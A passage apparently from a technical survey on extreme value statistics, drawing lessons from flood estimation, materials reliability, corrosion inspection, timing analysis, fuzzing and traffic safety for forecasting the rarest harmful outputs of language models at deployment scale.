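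The *bootstrap* draws many new samples from the observed excesses, with replacement, and refits the tail to each. *Socio-demographic inequalities in the maximum human lifespan* (2026) recommends it when there are too few exceedances for the delta method or ξ is close to zero. But *Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules* reports that the bootstrap has poor coverage. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) cautions that the bootstrap's upper limits may be too low, and finds that profile likelihood is usually the most conservative method at the upper end. Another weakness of the bootstrap is that no resample can contain an excess larger than the largest one observed.

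*Bayesian prediction* averages the distribution of the deployment maximum over all parameter values θ, weighted by their probability given the data:

Pr(Mₙ ≤ x | data) = average of F(x | θ)ⁿ over θ

The result covers both the uncertainty about the tail and the randomness of the deployment. A simple case shows what a difference this makes. Suppose the k excesses have mean ȳ, the tail is exponential, and the prior density of σ is proportional to 1/σ. The probability that a new excess is larger than y is then

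(1 + y/(kȳ))^(−k)

This is a GPD with ξ = 1/k, so uncertainty about the scale alone makes the predicted tail heavy, even when the true tail is exponential. With ten excesses, the level that one excess in 10,000 should pass rises from 9.2ȳ to 15.1ȳ. These probabilities are exactly calibrated over repeated tests if the tail is exponential, but averaging over σ does not correct for a tail of another shape.

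Belzile and Davison measured coverage in simulations. They drew 1,800 values, fitted a GPD to the highest 20, 40 or 60, and estimated the expected maximum of 9,000 values. With the delta method, upper limits with a stated error rate of 5% fell below the true value in about 30% of trials, or in 20% to 30% on a logarithmic scale. They advise never using delta-method intervals for return levels and similar measures of risk. Profile likelihood intervals usually contained the true value about as often as they should, but their upper limits could fail more than twice as often as stated. A refined version of the likelihood method corrected most of this with 60 exceedances, but its intervals were about a quarter wider.

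These failures occurred when extrapolating by only a factor of five, and in many of the trials the data came from an exact GPD. The errors more often understate the risk because maximum likelihood tends to underestimate ξ in small samples. A red team that extrapolates a thousandfold from 50 exceedances should expect worse errors.

### Testing calibration with repeated splits

A forecast is calibrated if events it gives a 90% probability happen 90% of the time. To check this, a team can score a large pool of queries, draw m of them as a test set, treat the rest as the deployment, and see whether the highest deployment score falls inside the forecast interval. The team should count misses above and below the interval separately, since only misses above it are dangerous.

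The interval has to cover the maximum rather than the return level. Even if the team knew an exponential tail perfectly, the highest of n scores would fall between 1.1σ below the return level and 3.0σ above it in 90% of deployments. A narrow interval around a precisely estimated return level would therefore miss most of the maxima.

The results of a thousand repeated splits are not independent. If m is 1,000 and the pool contains 100,000 queries, the riskiest query is in the deployment set 99% of the time, so nearly every split has the same outcome. The repetitions measure how much the forecast depends on the choice of test queries. To measure coverage, a team needs many separate pools, such as pools for different topics and models. With 76 independent pools, the observed coverage of a 90% interval has a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a true coverage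 of 75% but not 87%. To show that an upper limit fails less than 1% of the time, a team needs about 300 pools without a failure, by the rule of three.

Splits also detect an occupancy error only if the rare kind of input appears in the pool, and they test the extrapolation only up to the size of the pool.

Forecasters can use past errors to correct later forecasts. Schwarzer and Niekum fitted a linear correction to the forecasts for 33 passwords and applied it to seven others, which reduced the squared error to about a quarter. Such a correction removes error that is constant or varies linearly with the forecast. It can't remove the occupancy term, because two test sets with the same scores get the same corrected forecast even if only one of the two deployments contains a rare attack.

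Published forecasts for language models have hardly been tested in this way. Jones and colleagues report the average size of their errors and how often the forecasts were too low, and Schwarzer and Niekum report squared and median errors over repeated splits. These figures describe single-number forecasts, and neither paper tests how often an interval contains the deployment maximum. The Gumbel-tail forecast would have failed as an upper limit in 34% of the misuse cases. The forecast by Angell and colleagues comes closest to a calibration test. It gives a probability for each level, and the outcomes matched, but it involved very little extrapolation. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 topics, which would be enough to test intervals for a hundredfold extrapolation, but no existing pool allows the same test for a billion queries.

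## What flood estimation has learned about extrapolating tails

Hydrologists have fitted extreme value distributions to floods and rainfall since the 1940s, and later disasters have tested some of their forecasts. They usually extrapolate from decades of data to one or a few centuries, a much smaller step than going from a thousand test queries to a billion. Even so, some of their forecasts have been wrong by a factor of many thousands.

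### From annual maxima to a 100-year flood

The 100-year flood is the flow that a river's highest flow of the year has a 1% chance of exceeding. If the years are independent, the probability of at least one such flood within 30 years, the term of a typical US mortgage, is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. People often mistake the return period, here 100 years, for a waiting time. For this reason, Cheng, Peng and colleagues, in *Design-Life Levels for Environmental Extremes*, prefer to give a quantile of the highest value over the whole planning horizon, such as the level that this value has a 5% chance of exceeding.

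US federal agencies estimate such floods with a common procedure called Bulletin 17C, which England, Cohn and colleagues (2018) set out in *Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency*. It requires at least ten years of measurements. In outline, the analyst does the following:

1. List the highest flow of each year, or a range if the exact value is unknown.
2. Add evidence from before the gauge. For those years, state a *perception threshold*, the lowest flow that would have left a written record or a physical trace. A year without any trace then counts as a year below the threshold.
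3. Run a test for unusually small floods that would distort the fit, and treat them only as "below a certain flow".
4. Take logarithms and estimate their mean, standard deviation and skew (a measure of asymmetry). Where only a range is known, the *Expected Moments Algorithm* fills in the averages implied by the current estimates, updates the estimates and repeats until they settle.
5. Combine the site's skew with a *regional skew* estimated from many gauges, giving more weight to the more precise of the two.
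6. Compute the flow for the desired probability from a log-Pearson type III distribution, with a confidence interval, and compare it with similar rivers and with estimates from rainfall.

In a log-Pearson type III distribution, the logarithms of the flows follow a shifted gamma distribution. A federal council recommended it in 1967, and the guidelines are partly meant to have all agencies use the same method. The distribution is not one of the limit distributions of extreme value theory, but its skew plays much the same role as ξ. A positive skew gives a Pareto-type tail, a negative skew gives an upper limit, and zero skew gives a log-normal distribution, for which ξ is zero.

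In an invented example, the base-10 logarithms of 50 annual peaks, in cubic meters per second, have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The 100-year flood is then 406 m³/s with a skew of −0.4, 499 with zero skew and 609 with a skew of +0.4. The standard error of a skew estimated from 50 values is about 0.35, so analysts can hardly tell these cases apart from the record. If the skew estimated at the site is 0.4 and an equally precise regional estimate is zero, averaging them gives a skew of 0.2 and a 100-year flood of 552 m³/s. A regional analysis for California provides about as much information on the skew as 52 to 65 years of measurements at one site, compared with 17 years for the map that analysts had used before.

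A red team could pool data in the same way by estimating one ξ for many topics and letting each topic keep its own threshold and scale. Jones and colleagues fitted each topic separately to ten scores, but pooling their 19 topics would give 190 scores for each model. Pooling works for rivers because neighboring catchments share a climate and often a landscape. Two versions of a language model can share nearly all their training and still have different tails, since safety training targets the highest-scoring queries. One jailbreak may also work on many topics, in which case the scores are correlated and contain much less information than 190 independent ones. Bulletin 17C has to allow for a similar correlation between gauges.

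When only ordinary records are available, England and colleagues limit the method to floods with an annual probability of at least about 0.2%, the 500-year flood. For rarer floods, they require historical or geological evidence covering more than 1,000 years. Estimating the 500-year flood from a 50-year record is a tenfold extrapolation. At the same ratio, a red team would use 1,000 test queries to forecast a deployment of 10,000 queries.

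### The December 1999 rainfall in Vargas

In mid-December 1999, about 911 mm of rain fell in three days on the coastal state of Vargas in Venezuela. Landslides and debris flows killed an estimated 30,000 people. On the wettest day, 410 mm fell at Maiquetía airport, almost three times the previous daily record there. Engineers had fitted a Gumbel distribution to the airport's annual maxima, and it had passed the usual checks.

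The return periods below come from *A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards* (Sisson, Pericchi and Coles, 2005). Every row uses only data from before the disaster.

| Model and data | Return period of 410 mm in a day |
|---|---|
| Gumbel, annual maxima, maximum likelihood | 17.6 million years |
| Gumbel, annual maxima, Bayesian | 2.17 million years |
| GEV, annual maxima, maximum likelihood | 4,280 years |
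| GEV, annual maxima, Bayesian | 660 years |
| All days above a threshold, Bayesian | 260 years |
| The same, with two seasons fitted separately | 130 years |

The largest drop in the return period comes from estimating ξ instead of fixing it at zero. The Bayesian forecast shortens it further because the plausible parameter values include some with heavier tails. Daily data add the large storms that were not the largest of their year. The heaviest tail is in the "dry" season, which includes December, and fitting the whole year at once dilutes it with the milder extremes of the wet season. *On Bayesian Curve Fitting Via Auxiliary Variables* (2009) also found the heaviest tail in the dry season at the same airport. An event with a return period of 130 years has about a one-in-three chance of occurring within 50 years.

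Coles and Pericchi (2003) introduced this reanalysis in *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling*. They argue that design values derived from it might have reduced the damage, and that naive use of extreme value methods is likely to create a false sense of security. They also concede that it is easy to be wise after the event. The data predate the disaster, but they chose their improvements knowing what had happened.

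Süveges and Davison (2010) show in *Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis* how much estimates can vary with such choices. They fitted GPDs to the airport's rainfall from December to April, leaving out December 1999. With the top 3% of days as the tail, the estimate of ξ was 0.27 and the return period of 410 mm was about 600 years. With the top 1%, ξ was −0.03 and the return period was 30 million years. Neither fit looked poor, and each estimate of ξ had a standard error of 0.14. The higher threshold gave the far worse forecast, although statisticians generally expect a higher threshold to bring the data closer to the limit distribution.

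Süveges and Davison suspect a mixture of storm types. A common type with a light tail would account for most of the days around the top 1%, while a rarer type with a heavy tail would usually bring less rain but occasionally an enormous amount. Raising the threshold would then discard most of the evidence about the dangerous type. The same could happen in red teaming if one kind of attack mostly scores low but varies widely. Fitting each kind of attack separately would correspond to fitting each season separately, except that a red team would have to work out the categories itself instead of reading them from a calendar.

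Hurricane Mitch is a similar case to Vargas. When it struck Nicaragua in 1998, it sent more than twice as much water into Lake Managua as any earlier storm on record. Sisson and colleagues use the data from before Mitch to calculate a return period for this inflow, and get about 820,000 years with a Gumbel distribution, 916 years with a GEV and 311 years with a Bayesian GEV. Earlier analysts had noticed that the Gumbel distribution fitted the full series badly, and had dropped the smaller values until it fitted.

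A heavier-tailed forecast can be wrong, and preparing for it costs money. San Juan in Puerto Rico has 35 years of annual maxima, with no comparable disaster among them. Its estimated 100-year daily rainfall is 232 mm with the Gumbel distribution and 416 mm with the Bayesian GEV. Sisson and colleagues acknowledge that building for the higher value may be unaffordable. An AI developer faces a similar trade-off, since a filter strict enough for the heaviest plausible tail will also block many harmless requests.

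### Why short records favor the Gumbel type

The largest study of the question is by Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis, in *The battle of extreme value distributions* (2013). They fitted a GEV to the annual maxima of daily rainfall at 15,137 stations around the world, with records of 40 to 163 years. The average estimate of ξ rose from 0.077 for records of up to 50 years to 0.116 for those of more than 120. Long records might come from different climates than short ones, so Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis also cut 5,049 of the longer records into pieces and fitted the pieces. The curves they drew through these results give the following values:

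| Years in the record | Average estimate of ξ | Standard deviation of the estimates | Share of estimates below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 41% |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 33% |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 21% |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 12% |

For records of unlimited length, the curves level off at an average of 0.114 with a standard deviation of 0.045. Nearly all true values would then lie between 0 and 0.23, so daily rainfall would generally follow the Fréchet type.

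In short records, estimates of ξ are too low on average and scatter so widely that zero is almost always plausible. With 50 years of data, a true ξ of 0.114 is less than one standard deviation from zero, so a statistical test will usually fail to reject the Gumbel distribution (ξ = 0), and an analyst who prefers the simpler model will keep it. Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis object that failing to reject ξ = 0 is not evidence that ξ is zero. In a 136-year rainfall record from Athens, the Gumbel distribution would have looked appropriate from part of the data, but the full record shows that it is not. With the same location μ and scale s, the 1,000-year level is 6.9s above μ for a Gumbel distribution and 10.5s above it for ξ = 0.114.

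The Gumbel distribution can also fit poorly when the limit theorem supports it. Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis studied a daily rainfall distribution whose maxima have a Gumbel limit, using parameters typical of the stations and 87 rainy days a year. A GEV with ξ = 0.10 described the annual maxima better than a Gumbel distribution did, and even the maximum of ten million days had not converged satisfactorily to the Gumbel limit. For normally distributed scores, the best-fitting ξ at finite sample sizes is negative. A team that knows only that its scores belong to the Gumbel type therefore can't tell whether a straight-line forecast will be too high or too low.

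As a remedy, Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis pull each estimate toward the worldwide average:

corrected ξ = 0.114 + (0.045/SDₙ)(estimated ξ − averageₙ)

where averageₙ and SDₙ are the average and standard deviation for records of n years. A 50-year record with an estimate of −0.05 gets a corrected value of +0.06. Serinaldi and Kilsby (2014), in *Rainfall extremes*, supply similar formulas for threshold fits, also to avoid the systematic underestimation that short records cause.

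Red teams have no dataset comparable to the records from the 15,137 stations. The value 0.114 describes rainfall in millimeters and is meaningless for elicitation scores or toxicity ratings. To make a similar correction, developers would have to share queries from many models, topics and attack methods, all scored on the same scale. Even then, the average might shift with each generation of models.

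### Evidence from before the record began

The July 2021 flood in the valley of the Ahr, a small tributary of the Rhine in Germany, killed more than 130 people. The gauge at Altenahr had operated since 1946, and the official estimate of the 100-year flood, based on its record, was 241 m³/s. Later estimates put the 2021 peak at roughly three to four times that flow.

Geographers had used old water marks and documents to reconstruct the peaks of two earlier floods in the valley. They put the 1804 peak at about the size of the one in 2021, and the 1910 peak at about twice the official 100-year value. The official calculation left out both floods because they happened before the gauge was installed. The three floods came 106 and 111 years apart, so a flow of about 500 m³/s seems to return roughly once a century. Three events allow only a crude estimate, and reconstructed peaks are uncertain,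 but including the historical floods would have roughly doubled the estimated 100-year flood even before 2021.

Vargas, too, had a precedent. Belzile and Davison mention that during the floods of February 1951, a station in the mountains near Maiquetía recorded 529 mm in a day, more than the airport measured on its worst day in 1999. The airport's daily data begin only in 1961, so they don't cover the 1951 floods.

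Bulletin 17C uses perception thresholds to include historical flood evidence. Suppose that a town's chronicle would have mentioned any flow above 500 m³/s, and that it mentions two in 150 years. The analysis then uses the two floods and the fact that the flow stayed below 500 m³/s in the other 148 years. Where chronicles are missing, sediments and damaged trees can provide evidence of past floods. England and colleagues work through an example for the American River in California, using flood evidence that reaches back to the year 650.

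The red-teaming equivalent of historical flood records would be incident reports, published jailbreaks and the failures of earlier models. To use them properly, a team would need to know how serious a failure has to be before someone reports it, and how many conversations the reports cover. This is harder to establish than for floods, because an entire town notices a flood, while a user who has obtained instructions for a weapon has good reason to keep quiet. Developers also fix the failures they learn about. The flood of 1910 was good evidence about 2021 because the valley had much the same shape, but a jailbreak from 2024 may no longer work against a current model.

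### Physical knowledge and upper limits

The hydrologist Vít Klemeš argued in *Tall Tales about Tails of Hydrological Distributions* (2000) that half a century of increasingly elaborate mathematics had not made estimates of rare floods any more valid. A fitted curve gets much of its shape from ordinary years, and the processes that cause ordinary floods may have little to do with those that cause catastrophic ones. For example, soil absorbs part of the rain until it is saturated, and then nearly all further rain runs off. Annual maxima from years when the soil never became saturated do not show this change.

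Klemeš wanted estimates to start from such mechanisms. A hydrologist can simulate storms, including ones that narrowly missed the catchment, and calculate the resulting floods with a model of soil, slopes and channels. The Vargas case supports this view, and Süveges and Davison also conclude that combining atmospheric physics with statistics would give better estimates. But the hydrologist must also assign each storm a probability, which still requires some extrapolation. Bulletin 17C's test for influential small floods addresses a narrower part of the objection by keeping the years with the smallest floods from shaping the upper tail.

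A red team would apply this advice by finding out why near misses failed. If one internal mechanism produces most refusals, an input that switches it off could raise the elicitation probability from one in a million to nearly one, and no curve fitted to the ordinary scores would predict the jump. Hydrologists can rely on the conservation of water and energy, and nobody has comparably firm laws for the behavior of language models. But a red team can run experiments that a hydrologist can't, generating as many queries as its budget allows and using importance sampling to reach rare answers.

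For dams whose failure would kill many people, US engineers designed for the *probable maximum precipitation*, traditionally defined as the greatest depth of rain physically possible for a given place, area and duration. Meteorologists estimate it by scaling up the largest known storms to the highest humidity the location might experience. The standard method bases that humidity on the highest dew point in a record of at least 50 years. Critics objected that a 50-year maximum isn't a physical limit, because a record of 100 or 200 years would contain a higher one. They also objected to the implication that a dam designed this way carries no risk.

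*Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024), a US National Academies report, recommends abandoning the idea of a greatest possible rainfall. It redefines probable maximum precipitation as a depth of rain with an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded in a specified climate period. This makes the remaining risk explicit, but someone has to choose the probability, and estimating the corresponding depth requires extrapolating far beyond any record. In the long term, the report proposes simulating very large numbers of storms with high-resolution climate models.

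The corresponding step for a developer would be to state the probability of some output over a stated number of queries, instead of claiming that the model cannot produce it. Sisson and colleagues tried cutting off a GEV distribution at an assumed maximum rainfall, and advise doing so only when the limit is known with certainty. The upper limit of 1 on elicitation probabilities is certain, but assuming a lower one would be as doubtful as assuming a maximum rainfall.

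### Stationarity

Emil Gumbel warned in 1941 that extreme value theory applies to floods only if the data are homogeneous, with no systematic change of climate. Milly and colleagues argued in *Stationarity Is Dead* (2008) that human-caused climate change had invalidated the assumption that rivers vary within a fixed range, and that water managers needed methods that allow for change.

The usual *nonstationary* method lets the parameters of the GEV depend on time, for example

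μ(t) = μ₀ + μ₁t

The 100-year flood then changes from year to year, and the risk over a planning period follows from the separate annual probabilities by the same formula as the aggregate risk of many queries. If the annual probability rises steadily from 1% to 2% over 30 years, the total risk is 36%, compared with 26% if it stays at 1%.

Several replies defended stationary models. In *Stationarity: Wanted Dead or Alive?* (2011), Lins and Cohn pointed out that rivers have natural swings lasting decades, which are hard to distinguish from a trend. They argued that a simple model with well-understood flaws may be better than a sophisticated one that may not match reality. In a paper subtitled *Stationarity is immortal!*, Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014) added that a nonstationary model requires a predictable change, and that a trend fitted to past data does not by itself provide one.

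The uncertainty of a fitted trend is large. Suppose 50 annual maxima follow a Gumbel distribution with scale s, and an analyst fits a straight line to them by least squares. The slope's 95% margin of error amounts to about 0.74s over 30 years. A shift of that size roughly doubles or halves the probability of a rare flood. Natural swings would widen the margin further. This uncertainty is a good reason not to extrapolate a trend with no known cause, but it doesn't justify ignoring a change with a well-understood cause, such as a new dam or a warmer atmosphere that holds more moisture. Bulletin 17C does not cover rivers appreciably altered by reservoirs, watershed changes or other nonstationarities.

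In red teaming, the closest equivalent to a nonstationary flood model would be a forecast that depends on the model version and the current mix of queries. A developer knows the date of every update and can rerun the same test queries on the new version, whereas a hydrologist can't rerun past storms in today's climate. Changes in what users ask are harder to model, since a new jailbreak can spread within days, before there is a trend to fit.

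## What reliability engineering has learned from the worst sampled part

Engineers can check some assumptions of extreme value theory by experiment, because they can cut a hundred samples from the same steel and break them all, whereas a hydrologist has to wait for the next flood. They also face the same problem as a red team when they predict the worst flaw in a part that they can inspect only in places.

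### The weakest link

A chain breaks when its weakest link breaks. Let B(x) be the probability that a single link breaks under a load x. If the links are independent, a chain of n links holds with probability

[1 − B(x)]ⁿ

This is the formula for a maximum turned upside down. In a long chain, only the weakest links matter, so the result depends on B(x) at small loads. Suppose it behaves there like (x/x₀)^w, for some constants x₀ and w. Then

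Pr(chain holds load x) ≈ exp[−n(x/x₀)^w]

This is the Weibull distribution, and w is the Weibull modulus. A longer chain has the same modulus but a lower strength scale, which *Finite-Size Effects on Return Interval Distributions for Weakest-Link-Scaling Systems* (2013) gives as x₀/n^(1/w). With w = 10, a chain a thousand times as long is about half as strong, because 1,000^(1/10) is about 2.

The size effect depends heavily on w. *Average yielding and weakest link statistics in micron-scale plasticity* (2013) found values of w from 4.0 to 20.4 for the stress that deforms tiny specimens by a given amount. The longer chain would keep 18% of its strength at w = 4.0 and 71% at w = 20.4. If we reverse the signs so that the weakest link becomes the maximum, the tail index is ξ = −1/w, which differs by only 0.2 between these two cases.

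The Gumbel-tail method makes nearly the same assumption about queries, with 1 − p in place of strength, where p is the elicitation probability. The exponent in the earlier two-point example was 3.32, so once p is close to 1, a deployment a thousand times as large reduces 1 − p for the riskiest query by a factor of eight.

Engineers can test the weakest-link assumption by breaking specimens of different sizes. If the assumption holds, the modulus should stay the same and strength should fall as size increases, by the amount the formula predicts. A red team can similarly group its test queries into batches of 10 and 100 and check whether the highest scores per batch shift with batch size as the fitted tail predicts.

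Many materials do not meet the assumption of independent links. *Size effects in statistical fracture* (2009) explains that some accumulate a lot of damage before they break, and that elastic forces connect distant regions. Bertalan, Shekhawat and colleagues (2014), in *Fracture strength*, argue that the Weibull distribution is unstable in such cases, meaning roughly that small departures from it grow with the size of the sample. They question whether it applies to most practical cases. Katz, in *Atomistics of Tensile Failure in Fused Silica*, says that weakest-link models have not been proven to apply to real materials.

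Failures in separate conversations with a language model are more plausibly independent than failures in a cracked beam, because the conversations do not put stress on each other. Independence is less plausible within a long task, where an early lapse may make later ones more likely.

### Predicting the worst flaw from a small area

Gears and bearings often fail at an inclusion, a particle of oxide or other nonmetallic material trapped in the steel. Nobody can put a whole batch of steel under a microscope. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Extreme Value Analysis of Nonmetallic Inclusions in Steel* (2014), known as E2283, therefore predicts the longest inclusion in a large area from a few small ones:

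1. Take six specimens and polish a flat face on each.
2. Examine 150 mm² of each face and record the length of the longest inclusion.
3. Remove at least 0.3 mm of material, polish again and repeat, until each specimen has supplied four lengths. This makes 24 maxima.
4. Fit a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale s to the 24 lengths by maximum likelihood.
5. Calculate the length that one area in 1,000 should exceed, μ + 6.9s, and its 95% interval.

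The return period of 1,000 is the ratio of the reference area, 150,000 mm², to the 150 mm² of one inspected face. If a red team records the highest score in each batch of 100 queries, a deployment of a million queries contains 10,000 such batches, so the return period is 10,000. The distance of the extrapolation is the ratio of the reference area to the total area inspected, which for the steel is 150,000/3,600, or about 42. The equivalent for red teaming is n/m, the number of deployment queries per test query.

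Under the standard's formula, the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 2.4s. For example, if μ is 30 micrometers and s is 8, the predicted length is 85 micrometers, plus or minus 19. The formula assumes a Gumbel distribution, so the interval excludes uncertainty about ξ.

Two of the standard's rules are relevant to red teaming. It ranks linear regression as the easiest but least precise way to estimate the parameters, because regression gives the largest values too much weight. The Gumbel-tail method also uses regression, but fits only the ten highest scores rather than a full set of maxima. The standard also calls for rejecting outliers and polishing the specimen again. In an analysis of extremes, this can remove the most important observation, although the analyst must still report the outlier's length.

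ASTM's *Standard Practice for Extreme Value Analysis of Nonmetallic Inclusions in Steel* (2019, the current edition) excludes exogenous inclusions, which enter the steel from outside, from its analysis because their distribution is unpredictable. It requires a complete inspection for them, for example with ultrasound. Red teams have no equivalent way to inspect a model completely.

Corrosion engineers use the same method to estimate the thinnest spot of a pipe wall. *Application of Extreme Value Analysis to Corrosion Mapping Data* (Schneider, 2009) describes a pipeline system on an oil platform that was partly inaccessible. The analysis divided the ultrasonic map of the accessible part into blocks, took the minimum thickness of each block and fitted a Gumbel distribution for minima. For an area M times as large as one block, the scale s stays the same and the location falls by s log M. In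 the most corroded part of one pipe, a patch of 0.03 m² had a 5% probability of containing a spot thinner than 11 mm. If patches are independent, the probability for 3 m² is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

Neighboring spots on a pipe corrode together, so Schneider chose blocks large enough to weaken the correlation between them. Near-copies of one prompt pose the same problem for a red team, which can reduce it by keeping only the highest score from each group. The pipe also needed nine separate fits because some regions, such as the bottoms of low-lying pipes, had corroded more than others. For the hotter, inaccessible part, Schneider assumed twice the corrosion rate and then tried other values. Sensors later measured slower corrosion in one critical region than first assumed, but Schneider could not tell whether the corrosion had slowed down or the original estimate had been wrong.

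The choice of the Gumbel type is also questionable. ASTM recommends it for the deepest pits in corroded metal, based on a 1956 study of aluminum. In *A Bayesian block maxima over threshold approach applied to corrosion assessment*, Spearing and Hartog (2025) cite later experiments in which no data set followed a Gumbel distribution, and report that their own estimates of ξ for corrosion are usually negative. When ξ is negative, a Gumbel forecast tends to be too high, whereas for rainfall it was too low.

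Spearing and Hartog are more concerned about mixtures. Some pits stop growing early and others keep deepening, but an inspection report gives only the deepest pit in each tube. They simulated 200 tubes containing a mixture of two types and tried to predict the worst of 2,000 more. An ordinary GEV fit generally predicted too little corrosion and often understated the uncertainty. Their remedy is to set a threshold and record each shallower maximum only as "below the threshold". Those tubes still count toward the total, but the exact depths of their pits no longer affect the fitted tail. This removed the bias but made the estimate of ξ less precise.

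They then applied both methods to a real heat exchanger with 367 inspected and 3,489 uninspected tubes. Both methods fitted the inspected tubes well, but the ordinary fit predicted a lower maximum for the uninspected tubes, and with more certainty. They do not report the actual condition of the uninspected tubes, so only the simulations show which method is more accurate. Benstock and Cegla (2017), in *Extreme value analysis (EVA) of inspection data and its uncertainties*, recommend such forecasts when full inspection is impractical, but add that a forecast can never be as good as a full inspection.

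### How long can a program run?

A brake controller fails if it produces the correct result too late. Engineers therefore want to know the worst-case execution time, which *Probabilistic Models for the Execution Time in Stochastic Scheduling* (2020) defines as the longest time a program can take in its production environment. Static analysis derives a bound from the program's code and a model of the hardware. In measurement-based probabilistic timing analysis, engineers instead run the program many times on the real hardware, fit an extreme value distribution to the longest times, and calculate a time that only, say, one run in a billion should exceed.

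Estimating a program's worst-case running time from test runs works only if those runs are random in the same way as later ones. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, and some arrangements of the data slow a program down. On ordinary hardware, every test run might use a favorable arrangement while the finished product uses an unfavorable one. A cache that places data at random avoids this problem because every run, in testing or in use, draws its arrangement from the same distribution.

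In *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory*, Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan (2024) describe a study in which the longest times could follow any of the three limit types even though the cache was random, so assuming one type in advance could produce unsafe estimates. *Conditional Work Bounds and Timing Evidence for an Industrial NDT Scan Matcher* (2026) adds a useful reporting rule by labeling extrapolated values as diagnostics rather than timing estimates when the runs are dependent or the tail fits badly.

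Sampling randomizes a language model's repeated answers to one query in the way timing analysis requires, but it does not make the test queries representative.

The main objection to measuring execution times is that the tests may miss a slow path through the program. Each "if" in the code splits the program into two paths. *Probabilistic Models for the Execution Time in Stochastic Scheduling* describes it as reasonable to assume a well-behaved distribution of times along a single path, but not across paths. If only one input in a million triggers a slow error-handling routine, a test of 10,000 random inputs will probably miss it, which is the occupancy error again. The measured times may still fit an extreme value distribution perfectly.

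Engineers can choose paths from the code instead of waiting for random inputs to reach them. *Sciduction* (2012) describes GameTime, a tool that measures a small set of basis paths and uses them to calculate the times of the others. In one test, the program raised a number to an eight-bit exponent, which gave it 2⁸ = 256 paths. If switching each bit from 0 to 1 changes the time by a roughly fixed amount, nine measurements are enough to find the eight differences and one base time. GameTime's predicted distribution matched the actual times, and the tool identified the slowest input. *On Systematic Testing for Execution-Time Analysis* (2015) improved the accuracy and added error bounds.

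The guarantee depends on times adding up in this way. A language model also has no comparable list of paths. Its code performs much the same operations for every query, and the differences in behavior come from billions of numerical weights. A red team could test every branch of the code without learning anything about when the model refuses.

### Extrapolating a fuzzing campaign

The fuzzing study by Baez and colleagues is closer to red teaming because its fuzzer searches for failures, which in this case are differences in computation that could reveal a secret to an attacker. The method uses a two-step test to determine whether to extrapolate.

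While the fuzzer runs, the method takes the k largest differences found so far and divides their standard deviation by their mean. As in the method of moments, a higher ratio indicates a heavier tail. The method repeats this calculation for a range of k and fits the tail only if the ratio is below 1 + 1/(4k) for every k tried. It then extrapolates only if the fitted ξ is zero or negative.

Both steps have a weakness. An exponential tail has a ratio of 1 only for excesses over a threshold, but the published algorithm uses the full values, which makes the test much easier to pass. The scores 30, 18, 14, 12 and 11 from the earlier Hill example have a ratio of 0.46, well below the limit of 1.05, but their excesses over 10 have a ratio of 1.11, which fails. And if ξ comes out positive, which is when a much larger value is most likely, the algorithm forecasts only the largest difference seen so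 far, the least cautious forecast possible.

Baez and colleagues do not report what share of tails passed these checks, but they compare stopping rules on five small programs with four settings each. Their ratio test led to accurate forecasts in 17 of the 20 cases. A simpler rule, which stops after about 100 inputs without a new record, did so in 13. But they judged each case by the best of several runs, so one case counted as a success even though its average forecast was about 1,800 and the true maximum was about 1,100.

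The other forecasts were mixed:

| Test | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The password checker from the earlier example, five forecast lengths | The 95% interval missed the observed maximum at four of the five lengths, always on the low side |
| 14 small benchmarks | The average forecast was too low on six, by 3% to 19%, too high on five and exact on three |
| Nine larger Java libraries | The average forecast was too high on all nine, by 33% to 207% |

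On most of the small benchmarks, the forecast covered fewer new inputs than the fuzzer had already tried, so these errors arose with hardly any extrapolation. The strongest rival method did worse, with forecasts that were too low on 11 of the 14. Baez and colleagues emphasize that no forecast was too low for the nine Java libraries, but this is weak evidence that the method generally errs on the safe side. In four of the nine, the fuzzer had already found the largest difference that would appear in the whole run, and the fitted tail extended past it.

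The fuzzer also changes its inputs in response to earlier results, so the samples are neither independent nor identically distributed. Baez and colleagues assume the process eventually stabilizes, and they resample blocks of consecutive results to preserve the dependence. They limit their claim to the worst difference the current fuzzing campaign is likely to find, which may be far from the program's true worst case.

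### Do near misses predict crashes?

Traffic engineers can test whether near misses predict failures because the police keep records of crashes. A common measure of a near miss is the *post-encroachment time*, the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another arriving there on a crossing path. A time of zero means a collision. Engineers reverse the sign, fit an extreme value distribution to the closest calls, and calculate the probability of a value of zero or above. They then multiply this probability by the number of periods in a year to get an annual crash rate.

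Songchitruksa and Tarko, in *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, filmed intersections with traffic lights for eight hours each. They found a promising relationship between their forecasts and the recorded numbers of right-angle crashes, but the forecasts had a large variance because they are sensitive to ξ. In the basic fit for one intersection, the highest reversed time in each quarter of an hour has a location of −4.67 seconds, a scale of 1.21 and a ξ of −0.237 (standard error 0.061). This implies one crash in about 35,000 quarter-hours, or roughly one a year. With the other values unchanged, raising ξ by one standard error makes crashes more than 50 times as frequent under the fit, and lowering it by one standard error makes them impossible because the tail ends before zero.

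In a simulation, Songchitruksa and Tarko found that a few weeks of observation would give estimates about as precise as three years of crash records. This time saving is the best argument for using near misses. *Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* (2014) had the same problem of variance with 4,189 lane changes on 29 stretches of freeway, each observed for about three hours. It recommends comparing return levels instead of crash rates because return levels are much more stable.

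Near misses also need to have the same cause as the failures. When a queue blocks an intersection, cars creep past each other with very short gaps. Songchitruksa and Tarko worried that counting them all would exaggerate the risk, while ignoring them would make a congested intersection look safe. They experimented with filtering out slow vehicles, using the time each one took to cross as a stand-in for its speed. A red team has to make a similar choice when a model quotes a harmful request to refuse it and the judge gives the answer a middling score.

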